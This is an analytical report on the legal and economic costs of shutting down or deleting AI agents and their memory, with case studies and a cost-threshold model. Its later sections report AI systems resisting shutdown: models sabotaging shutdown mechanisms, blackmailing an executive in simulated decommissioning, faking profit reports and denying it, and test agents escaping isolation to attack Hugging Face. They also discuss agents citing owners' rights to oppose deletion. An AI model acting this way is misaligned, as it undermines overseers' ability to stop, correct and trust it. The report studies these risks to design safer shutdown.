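When a government takes property through forfeiture, the owner may get no compensation. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), a woman lost her share of a car because her husband had used it with a prostitute without her knowledge. The US Supreme Court held that Michigan owed her nothing, because it had lawfully acquired the car through forfeiture and not through its power to take property for public use. Since 2000, federal law has given innocent owners a defence in most civil forfeiture cases. A provider's customer, such as the wholesaler, would need an ownership interest of its own to use that defence, so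 legal recognition of interests in an agent's accumulated state could also benefit innocent customers.

A freezing order could instead hinder a shutdown. English courts grant these orders to stop a defendant from hiding assets before judgment, and the standard wording forbids the defendant to dispose of assets or diminish their value. If an agent's account counted as an asset, its owner might need the court's permission to wipe it. Pausing the agent would be less likely to breach the order, although a long pause could also reduce the account's value.

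Forfeiture would end that problem by giving the government an owner's power to destroy the agent. But governments often sell what they confiscate, and a purchasing agent sold with its false supplier record intact could start paying the wrong company again. British law now lets courts order the destruction of seized cryptoassets if selling them would be against the public interest, for example by helping criminals. This power might cover an agent's identity token but would not cover an ordinary memory file.

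## What happened when companies removed agents and models people relied on

In July 2026, several of China's largest AI apps shut down the agents their users had built. New government rules prompted the shutdowns but did not require most of them, and the companies largely decided how much notice to give and what users could keep. The shutdowns are probably the largest case so far of people losing AI agents they had spent months or years shaping.

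### What the Chinese rules required

In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. シティユーワ法律事務所, a Japanese law firm, translates the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Workplace assistants, customer service and education tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

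The Measures allow AI companions for adults but forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors. They also forbid flattering users into a dependence that damages their real relationships. A provider must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Officials can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much more serious threat to a large app than the fine.

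Two articles deal with what users have built up in a service. Article 20 requires providers to give advance notice before a service ends, where possible, but sets no minimum period. Article 16 requires them to let users copy and delete their chat history. Providers must also implement "data property rights" according to law, but the article doesn't specify who holds those rights. The December 2025 draft, translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, gave users only the option to delete their chat history.

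Article 16 of the Measures lets users copy their chats, so The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* goes too far in saying that the Measures give users no right to take their data with them. The right to copy chats does not extend to a working character, or to its memory in a form that another service can load.

### Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao

Tencent acted first, removing the section for user-built agents from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance gave Doubao users 12 days' notice that their agents would stop working on 15 July. The company attributed this to "product function adjustments", according to Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*. Alibaba notified Qwen users on the morning of 4 July, giving human-like and user-created agents until 10 July and all others until 15 July.

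Doubao then kept agents' settings and old chats readable until 15 October. Users could take screenshots or export text, but could not download everything at once. An Economic Observer article, republished by 虎嗅 as *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), describes one user with tens of thousands of messages who would have had to scroll through and select them. ByteDance directed people to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. The same article reports that some data could move there but not the memory of past conversations, while The Next Web describes users starting from scratch.

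Qwen's users probably had less than two weeks to copy anything. The Qwen notice reproduced in 东方财富网's *豆包、千问齐宣布：将于7月15日下线智能体功能* (2026) said they would lose access to settings and chats at shutdown, and Chen reports the same. TechNode (2026) reports that both apps let users view their chats until October, but the notice is better evidence. The first of Qwen's closing dates fell five days before Article 16 came into force.

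It is less clear whether ByteDance destroyed the Doubao data in October. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, write that ByteDance would permanently delete the data. The notice, as quoted in IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), promised only to handle the data under the privacy policy, after which users could not view or restore them in the app. A company could comply with that wording and still keep a copy, which an investigator might find even though users had lost their agents.

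Nobody has published the number of people affected. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen had 167 million, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited by The Next Web, but many of these users may never have built an agent. ByteDance's last count of agents was in 2024, when there were more than 8 million and Doubao had only 26 million monthly users.

### What the companies chose

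Both apps also withdrew agents for ordinary tasks, even though the Measures exempt such agents. A ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer that the Measures were the direct cause. Some users had turned tool agents into romantic partners, including agents meant for practising a spoken language, and Doubao could not review so many user-made agents to the required standard. Removing all of them was the easiest way to avoid the risk.

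Other services stayed open. MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye, told the same newspaper that it had a compliance plan and expected no major changes. ByteDance still let people build human-like agents in Maoxiang and in its development tool Coze, according to *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (吕, 2026). The government had not yet published detailed standards, which helps to explain why the biggest apps were cautious. According to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026), Alibaba's closure would last until the company could work out how to comply. An analyst quoted by Ma and Zhang thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited prospects.

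For a company in this position, keeping the agents was legally riskier than removing them. Under the Measures, the company could face penalties for an unsafe companion but not for closing a safe one, provided users received notice and could copy their chats.

### Complaints, but apparently no lawsuit

*‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) reports that some users uninstalled the apps in protest and others urged people to telephone the authorities and the companies. Some offered to pay or prove their age to keep the agents. One woman had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a Doubao agent she had modelled on her former boyfriend. She joined a "rights-protection group", moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on another platform, but told Sixth Tone that it never felt the same (*China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026).

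Nobody seems to have sued or invoked Article 127 of the Civil Code, which covers virtual property. The complaints did not delay anything. In mid-October the deadline for Doubao's data still stood, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026). Users would have found it hard to sue in time, and many had chatted with their agents for free, so they had no payment to recover.

爱范儿 also explains that copying the chats did not satisfy people, because a character's manner comes from its written persona, the underlying model, the way the system selects old memories and the provider's safety rules. Users who rebuilt their agents elsewhere found that the voice, reasoning and memory had all changed.

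### GPT-4o

A company can cause the same reaction without changing any stored data. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu, although many people had used GPT-4o for more than a year. Users kept their chats and saved memories, but a different model now answered them, which counts as retraining in this report.

Users immediately protested GPT-4o's removal under the slogan #Keep4o. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have the model back, and he soon promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI could easily restore the model because it still had the weights and was still selling access to software developers.

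Huiqian Lai's 2026 paper, *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, examines 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice was a main reason individual complaints turned into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts reflect the views of the most vocal users, so they don't measure how common either kind of reliance was.

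OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, when it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used the earlier complaints to give newer models a warmer style and more personality settings. The percentage probably understates the demand, because only paying customers could select GPT-4o by then. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

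A petition to keep the model gathered more than 20,000 signatures, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Some business customers could use GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until April, and developers kept access for the time being. No reported lawsuit seems to have sought the model's return.

The lawsuits that were filed over GPT-4o probably gave OpenAI less reason to keep it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. Seven more suits followed in November, with claims about suicides and delusions. OpenAI did not give these suits as its reason for retiring the model.

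### Replika in 2023

Luka had faced a similar dispute over its companion app, Replika, three years earlier. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. At about the same time, Luka disabled erotic role-play with Replika's companions for users everywhere. The order applied only to Italy, so it is uncertain how far it caused the wider change.

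Users kept their accounts and their companions' names and appearance, but many felt that their companion had been replaced. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the version of 30 January. Users had demanded this rollback, which undid for them a restriction the company had introduced partly for safety.

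Julian De Freitas and colleagues used the episode as a natural experiment in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They found that users who thought their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. Follow-up experiments also supported perceived identity change as the explanation. In surveys, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other products.

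People react in similar ways when a whole service closes. The communication researcher Jaime Banks questioned 58 users of Soulmate, another companion app, around the time it shut down in 2023. According to 爱范儿, some told their companion what was about to happen, and some planned a last scene together. Several saw the closure as a literal or metaphorical death.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

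In November 2025 Anthropic publicly committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released or used heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed about its successors, without promising to act on them.

Anthropic gave four reasons for retiring models more gently. Some users value a particular model and lose something when it goes. Researchers can still learn from old models. The models themselves might have morally relevant interests, although Anthropic regards this as uncertain. Anthropic also hoped to improve safety by giving models less reason to resist retirement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued against being shut down and replaced, and had sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it no acceptable way to object.

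The commitment does not keep old models in service. Anthropic explained that the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired in January 2026. In February it announced that paying users could still chat with the model and developers could request access.

Preserving weights makes a retirement closer to a pause than a deletion. It doesn't preserve a customer's memory or skill files, which need their own arrangements. Users would probably struggle to enforce Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, since Anthropic made it in a public statement and not in their contracts. A deletion order or Anthropic's insolvency could also override it.

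### Why some protests worked

| Case | Trigger | Act | What users kept | Resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, July 2026 | New rules | Stopped user-built agents, then closed access to their data | Readable chats for three months | Complaints, calls to officials | No reversal |
| Qwen, July 2026 | New rules | Stopped agents and closed access together | Whatever they had copied | Complaints | No reversal |
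| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | Replaced the model | Chats and memory | Online campaign | Restored to subscribers within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Low use, according to OpenAI | Replaced the model | Chats and memory | Petition | Retired on schedule |
| Replika, February 2023 | Safety concerns and regulatory pressure | Restricted behaviour | Account and companion | Online protest | Old version restored to earlier users |
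| Claude models, since 2025 | Cost of serving old models | Retired models but kept the weights | Depends on the product | Some attachment to old models | One retired model still available |

Yuanbao is missing from the table because reports give few details of what its users could keep.

Two companies reversed their decisions under public pressure, and both could do so easily because they had kept the old version. If OpenAI had destroyed GPT-4o's weights in August 2025, no campaign could have brought the model back. Keeping a copy makes a mistaken shutdown easier to correct, but it also gives people who oppose a justified shutdown a reason to campaign for the system's return.

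Protest worked less well once companies had stronger reasons not to reverse their decisions. Restoring the agents on Doubao and Qwen would have meant taking on the new safety duties. By February 2026, OpenAI had spent six months moving people to newer models and was defending lawsuits over the old one. No court order restored or preserved an agent in any of these cases. The companies that changed their decisions did so because customers were angry and might leave.

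The wholesaler would probably resist in other ways. A business doesn't usually mourn its purchasing agent, but it can negotiate notice periods, keep its own backups or threaten to move its spending. The people in Lai's study who relied on GPT-4o for work resemble it more closely than companion users do, though they were mostly individuals without negotiated contracts. The well-known cases are the ones that caused an outcry. AI companies regularly retire older models that developers use, usually with months of notice, and most of these retirements attract little attention outside the industry.

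Few of the shutdowns were urgent either. OpenAI came closer to an emergency in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, began restoring the previous version on 28 April and took about a day to finish. Hardly anyone objected, but users had had only a few days to get used to the faulty version. The wholesaler's agent, by contrast, ran for five months before anyone noticed the false supplier record.

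## How legal claims change the decision to stop an agent

The provider had no decision to make during the five months when nobody noticed the false supplier record. Once someone finds it, the provider has to weigh the risk of letting the agent run against the cost of stopping it, and any legal claim to the agent's memory adds to that cost. No published work seems to set out this calculation, so this report uses its own model below, with invented figures.

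### A threshold for deletion

Suppose the provider must either delete the agent's whole memory or let the agent run on. If it cares only about its own expected costs, it will delete when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *V* + *C*.

On the left, *p* is the chance that the agent causes serious harm if it keeps running, and *L* is the resulting loss. The provider would bear a share *s* of that loss, through lawsuits, fines or lost business. On the right, *V* is what the provider itself loses by deleting the memory, such as the customer's future fees, and *C* is what it must pay to anyone with a claim.

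Suppose a fraud involving the agent would cost other businesses $5 million. The provider would bear 40% of that, or $2 million, and deleting the agent would cost it $50,000 in fees. If nobody has a claim, the provider will delete the agent once *p* exceeds 2.5%, because 2.5% of $2 million is $50,000. If it must also pay the wholesaler $150,000, the threshold rises to 10%.

Whether 10% is too high depends on everyone's losses. If the wholesaler really loses $150,000, deletion costs the two companies $200,000 together, while letting the agent run puts the full $5 million at risk. Deletion is then worthwhile overall when the chance of harm exceeds 4%. A provider that owes nothing deletes too readily, at 2.5%, because it ignores the wholesaler's loss. If it must pay full compensation, it waits too long, because it counts all of the wholesaler's loss but only 40% of the harm to other businesses.

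| Share of the harm the provider bears | Threshold with no compensation | Threshold with $150,000 compensation | Best threshold overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| 25% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Full compensation produces the right decision only if the provider also bears all the harm. A provider that bore all the harm but owed the wholesaler nothing would delete the memory too early, at a 1% risk. If the provider bears 40% of the harm, a payment of $30,000 would give the right threshold. If it bears 25% or less, any compensation makes it too slow to delete the memory. The wholesaler may still deserve the money, since it did nothing wrong, but making the provider pay would then leave other businesses exposed for longer.

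### Court orders that delay a stop

Compensation corresponds to what Calabresi and Melamed called a liability rule. An injunction, by contrast, delays the shutdown. Suppose a court orders the provider to keep the agent running for 14 days while the parties argue, and each day carries a 1% chance of the $5 million loss. The chance of the loss over that period is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13.1%, so the order has an expected cost of about $656,000. That is more than three times the $200,000 that deletion would have cost the two companies. The expected cost passes $200,000 on the fifth day.

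An order that only requires the provider to keep the files would avoid nearly all of this burden, because the provider could pause the agent and store a copy. An order to keep the agent active would be much more burdensome. American courts have made a comparable order about automated software. Perez recounts how LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company whose software collected data from LinkedIn's pages, and how hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction against the block. An appeals court upheld the injunction twice. LinkedIn won on its contract terms in November 2022, more than five years after the dispute began. A judge would probably be less willing to keep an agent running if it might commit fraud, but the provider would first have to prove the danger.

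The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills before Congress, would avoid this delay when the government orders a stop. A company could ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary decided. The bill would also require preserving the model's weights and operating records, which would make a mistaken stop easier to reverse.

### Pausing and rolling back

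The same calculation applies to milder acts. The table assumes, as before, that the provider bears 40% of a $5 million loss. For a ten-day pause, *p* is the chance of harm during those ten days. For a rollback, it assumes that restoring the month 8 copy removes the danger as completely as deletion would.

| Act | Provider's own loss | Wholesaler's loss | Threshold with no compensation | Threshold with full compensation | Best threshold overall |
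|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day pause | $2,000 | $10,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.24% |
| Rollback to month 8 | $20,000 | $60,000 | 1% | 4% | 1.6% |
| Deletion | $50,000 | $150,000 | 2.5% | 10% | 4% |

A provider that suspects a fault should therefore pause the agent long before there is enough evidence to justify deleting anything. The pause also gives engineers time to find out how large the risk is.

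If a rollback removes the danger, deletion is not worth its extra cost. But an older copy could contain a second false record that nobody has found. Deletion costs the two companies $120,000 more than rollback, so it is the better choice overall if the rolled-back agent would still have more than a 2.4% chance of causing the $5 million loss. A provider that had to compensate the wholesaler in full would not delete until that chance reached 6%.

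### Uncertain claims and large numbers of agents

In practice, the provider would have to guess what it would owe, because no court seems to have ruled on an agent's memory. Even a claim that would probably fail can discourage a shutdown. Suppose the wholesaler has a 30% chance of winning $150,000, and the provider would spend $60,000 on lawyers whether it won or lost. The expected cost of the claim is $105,000, which raises the threshold for deletion from 2.5% to 7.75%.

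Managers may react to such a claim even more strongly than the arithmetic implies, because the wholesaler will complain as soon as its memory is deleted, while the businesses that deletion protects may never learn they were in danger.

A provider may also find the same fault in thousands of agents. If 2,000 agents with the same risk fail independently, the costs and the expected harm grow together, and the thresholds stay roughly where they were. The thresholds change if all the agents could fail at once. The total loss would then be $10 billion, and the provider's 40% share would be $4 billion, but a provider with only $1 billion could lose no more than that. Deleting all 2,000 memories would cost it $400 million, including compensation, so it would wait until the risk reached 40%, although deletion would be worthwhile overall at any risk above 4%.

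Arbel and colleagues argue that holding people liable for their agents' actions won't always control the agents. The responsible person may live in another country, be impossible to find, or be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay a court award.

Sometimes only a few of the agents are faulty and the provider does not know which. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 contain a false record, and each of those 20 has a 50% chance of causing a $5 million loss within ten days. The expected harm is $50 million, of which the provider would bear $20 million. Pausing all 2,000 agents to check them would cost the provider $4 million and its customers $20 million, so the pause is worthwhile overall. The provider would pause them if it had to bear only its own $4 million. But if it also had to compensate every customer for the pause, it would pay $24 million to avoid $20 million in expected harm, so it would let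 the agents run.

Customers whose agents were sound could reasonably object to this pause, and a court might agree. Perez describes a similar dispute after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, when the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension, criticising the assumption that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew its order and issued another that had the same effect. An appeals court later held that the second order did not violate the injunction, which covered only the first.

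### When an agent lets people switch it off

The threshold model assumes that an agent stops when its provider tells it to. Computer scientists have paid more attention to whether an agent would allow this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Unlike the AI in Salib and Goldstein's game, this robot has no competing goals. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

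The robot moves first. It can bypass the person and act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

Suppose a purchasing agent is considering an order that it thinks has a 60% chance of gaining its user $100 and a 40% chance of losing $100. Placing the order immediately is worth $20 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the agent waits, a user who knows whether the order is good will allow it only if it is good, so waiting is worth 60% of $100, or $60. The agent therefore does best by waiting and leaving its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is best whenever the person chooses rationally and the agent believes that its action could turn out either good or bad.

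Real people make mistakes. If the user in this example chose wrongly more than 40% of the time, the agent would do better by placing the order without waiting. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting over its next-best option is

Δ = *σ*²E[*π*′] − |*μ*|Pr(correction).

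Here *σ*² measures the robot's uncertainty about the action's value, and *μ* is its average estimate of that value. E[*π*′] measures how strongly the person's choice responds to the action's true value, and Pr(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty increases the robot's incentive to wait, but unwarranted uncertainty makes it less useful.

Later work has kept this emphasis on uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

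A legal claim changes the person's payoffs in the game. Suppose the user in the example would owe somebody $150 for stopping the agent. The user would then let even the bad order go ahead, because it loses only $100. The user wouldn't stop the agent even if it were willing to stop. Waiting would be worth $20, the same as placing the order immediately, so the agent would also have no reason to wait.

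This extension goes beyond the paper, which models only one person and leaves the effect of adding another to future work. Under a compensation claim, whoever controls the switch always owes money to a second person, and training an agent to accept shutdown would not remove that debt.

### Could an agent cite its owner's rights?

An agent cannot sue, but it could tell an engineer that deletion would destroy the wholesaler's property. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have recorded an agent making this argument, although agents have resisted shutdown in other ways. OpenAI's o3 and other models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms. Perez describes a study of 13 models, with more than 100,000 trials, in which some did so in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. When Anthropic threatened leading models with decommissioning in a simulated company,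 they blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs.

These experiments put models in extreme situations, and the models often suspected a test. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, one of the lowest rates for any kind of misbehaviour measured. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a review of such tests, concludes that the tests don't show that AI systems want to survive.

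There are also theoretical doubts. The standard argument for predicting catastrophe is that an agent cannot pursue its goals once it is off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that this argument needs further assumptions, including an account of how agents balance conflicting goals.

An agent could cite its owner's rights without wanting to survive. If the wholesaler had told it to protect the company's assets, and the law counted its memory as one of them, objecting to deletion would follow from its instructions. Some such objections would be useful. An agent that warned an engineer about a court order to keep certain files could prevent an expensive mistake.

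An agent is dangerous when it acts on its own view of the law, for example by copying its files to another server or ignoring the command to stop. A firm instruction to allow shutdown may not prevent this. In the study of 13 models, most were more likely to resist when researchers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages.

An agent might also mislead people about what its memory is worth. Perez cites a case study in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it. If the purchasing agent exaggerated the savings from its memory, the provider could overestimate *V* and *C* and wait too long to delete it.

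Some agents obey too easily. In another case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A legal claim to the agent's state would be valuable to an owner in that position without discouraging any legitimate shutdown.

### Liability for failing to stop

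Liability for leaving an agent running is the main counterweight to claims over stopping it, and it increases *s*. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 has become the first major test of that liability. The company was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to communicate and set up a message board. According to KQED, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. About 700 agents then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

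Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. Perez reports that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. These were experimental agents under OpenAI's control, so no customer's claim seems to have prevented a shutdown. OpenAI failed to stop them because it did not know what they were doing, and a provider that lacks this knowledge has no occasion to compare *p* with a threshold.

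California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

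The suit relies on general state law. Bonta claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair business practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the whole community. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the incident. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

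One passage of the complaint argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. In the threshold model, this means that *s*, the provider's share of the harm, is too low. If the suit succeeds, other providers will expect to bear more of the harm their agents cause. In the wholesaler's case, raising the provider's share from 40% to 80% would lower the threshold for deletion with full compensation from 10% to 5%.

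Liability can also make providers delete memories too readily, because fines and surrendered profits can exceed the harm. If they brought a provider's expected cost to 150% of the loss, the provider would delete memories once the risk reached about 2.7%, below the best threshold of 4%, and customers would lose some memories that were worth keeping.

No court has yet ruled on California's allegations. They concern poor safeguards and monitoring more than a decision to keep running a system known to be dangerous, so a victory for the state might do little to clarify when a provider must delete a customer's agent. Perez notes that SB 53, California's separate law on advanced AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents but does not give anyone the power to interrupt a model.

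The incident had already harmed OpenAI before California sued. In August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The harm to a provider therefore includes investigations and lost time as well as anything a court awards.

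Liability can speed up a shutdown only if somebody has both the authority and the technical means to carry it out. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible in principle but nobody had provided for one, cases involving deepfakes, fraud and other informational or economic harms usually lacked the legal authority, while cases involving physical harms or agents usually lacked the technical means.

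The 80% figure may overstate the problem, because the database contains only publicly reported incidents and probably misses many that somebody stopped early. The finding about what was missing is less certain than the overall figure, because the two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of incidents before Perez's procedure resolved their disagreements.

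## Legal and technical designs that keep shutdown cheap

The authority and the technical means to stop an agent have to exist before anyone needs them. Providers, customers and lawmakers can also arrange in advance that stopping an agent destroys less, or that someone with a claim to its memory is paid instead of being able to delay the shutdown. Researchers have built prototypes of the technical designs. The legal designs come mostly from other industries, so their effect on agents is largely inferred.

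### Keeping authority separate from memory

If the purchasing agent's passwords are stored with its memory files, stopping it safely may require locking or wiping those files. The operator can instead keep all credentials on a separate server that issues short-lived ones to the agent, then stop new orders by refusing to renew those credentials. The wholesaler keeps the agent's notes, and the files remain available to a court or a lender.

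The weakness is that authority can spread to other credentials and agents. Zhu and Wang point out that an agent may already have used its credential to create further credentials, as well as to start jobs that outlast the original one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) discusses one remedy, a "heartbeat", in which a sub-agent's credential works only while its parent regularly proves that it is still running. The sub-agent therefore loses its authority soon after the parent stops. A network fault could presumably cut off healthy sub-agents in the same way.

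*VERA* (2026) deals with agents that have authority from more than one source. Suppose the wholesaler's buying and finance departments have each authorised the same payment agent. Cancelling one grant should leave the agent active, because the other still covers it, but cancelling both should stop it. An operator who assessed each cancellation separately would wrongly conclude that the agent could carry on even after both were cancelled.

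An agent's memory can also contain permissions written in ordinary language. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an outdated rule and its replacement, then asked an agent to make a decision. In one scenario, the outdated rule let a single reviewer approve a software release. No system handled the change correctly in every case. Two returned both rules, ranked the outdated one higher in every scenario, and led agents to the unsafe choice in more than 40% of trials. The agents saw the text of each rule but not the label marking one as revoked.

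Shen and colleagues then built a guard that checks each record's status as the agent reads it. The guard withheld outdated rules when the memory system exposed their status label or when the old and current rules plainly conflicted. Without a similar check, the purchasing agent could receive new credentials after a stop and still follow an old note saying that small orders need no approval.

### Revocation that reaches other businesses

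*Law at the Speed of AI* applies this separation across companies. Each registered agent carries a signed credential, which a checking program examines before the agent acts. The agent's principal or a trigger in a contract can revoke the agent's authority, which also revokes every derived credential. The system then notifies the checking programs of the businesses that deal with the agent, and those programs refuse it. A business that misses the notice can accept the revoked credential only until it expires.

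The notice also matters legally. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had let his wife order goods on his behalf and then became insane, which ended her authority. He still had to pay a trader who did not know about his insanity. Under the proposed scheme, a contract could treat a transmitted cancellation as notice to the supplier. Binding businesses outside the contract would require legislation.

Where stopping the agent completely would be costly, the scheme can narrow its authority instead. For example, the purchasing agent could keep tracking deliveries but lose the power to pay anyone. The system also records both when the agent lost its authority and when it stopped running. If it lost its authority at 10:00 and stopped running at 10:07, a payment it made at 10:04 was unauthorised, and the contract can specify in advance who bears the loss.

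The parties can also agree on damages and a period for fixing a breach. However, the scheme delays revocation until that period ends. If each day carried a 1% chance of a $5 million loss, as in the earlier example, the expected loss over a seven-day period would be about $340,000. The contract would therefore need an exception for emergencies.

The scheme is only a proposal. Simulations are still under way, and no formal specification yet supports the claim that the scheme prevents certain failures by design. Most of the paper's authors work for Nooriam, which has filed provisional patent applications on the design, and three also work for LexChip, another applicant. They therefore have a commercial interest in the compulsory registration the paper recommends.

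*Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that people can operate agents outside the scheme. Those agents keep running and can deal with any business that does not check credentials. A fraudulent supplier would have no reason to refuse the purchasing agent's money, so the wholesaler would depend on its bank to check credentials.

### Snapshots and records of origin

A better design for the wholesaler combines dated snapshots with a log of every later change and its source. An engineer can restore a snapshot from before the false supplier record, then reapply the later changes, leaving out that record and whatever came from it. The wholesaler would keep most of its notes, so it would have much less reason to oppose the rollback. More frequent backups alone would barely help, because any clean copy would still have to predate the false record.

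*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a working system with many of the necessary parts. The system never changes or deletes a log entry in normal operation, and it works out its current memory by replaying the log. It also saves periodic versions with Git, a tool for tracking changes in code. An investigator can trace any fact to the cycle of work that created it. In one 56-second episode, the agent called language models six times and tools five times, and the logs alone were enough to reconstruct what it did.

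Brady ran one copy of the system for one operator over 23 days and produced 41.3 megabytes of logs. At that rate, 14 months of logs would fill less than a gigabyte, so storage should not be the obstacle. The deployment shows that someone can explain an agent's past decisions, but it would be harder to show that an agent works properly after a selective repair.

Ordinary memory systems lack many of the records needed for such a repair. Ding and colleagues tested seven systems on nine kinds of fault and scored them on 15 duties, such as reporting current permissions and logging a rollback. A reference program written to follow the rules met all 15. Three systems that stored events as text each met seven, whether they retrieved recent events, similar events or all of them. A version of the memory product Mem0 met only three, because it reduced events to short facts and lost the permissions and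 links attached to them. The tests used small models, so a stronger model might infer more from the text.

Records of where each memory came from make repair easier. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, found that they helped most in recovering a poisoned memory, on a benchmark built alongside the project. But deleting everything from a bad source can also remove good facts that share a summary with false ones. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks and repairs, counts that loss as a failure too.

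The log must also include the contents that the agent read and used. According to *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), an investigator generally cannot tell which memory led to an action from a list of operations and times alone.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that a rollback covers only the derived entries that somebody has found. It argues that users should be able to contest a repair after the provider declares it finished. The wholesaler's buyers, who know its suppliers, might spot an error that an engineer missed. A restored copy should also receive new credentials, because an old snapshot may contain permissions that have since been withdrawn.

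### Exporting the memory or sealing it

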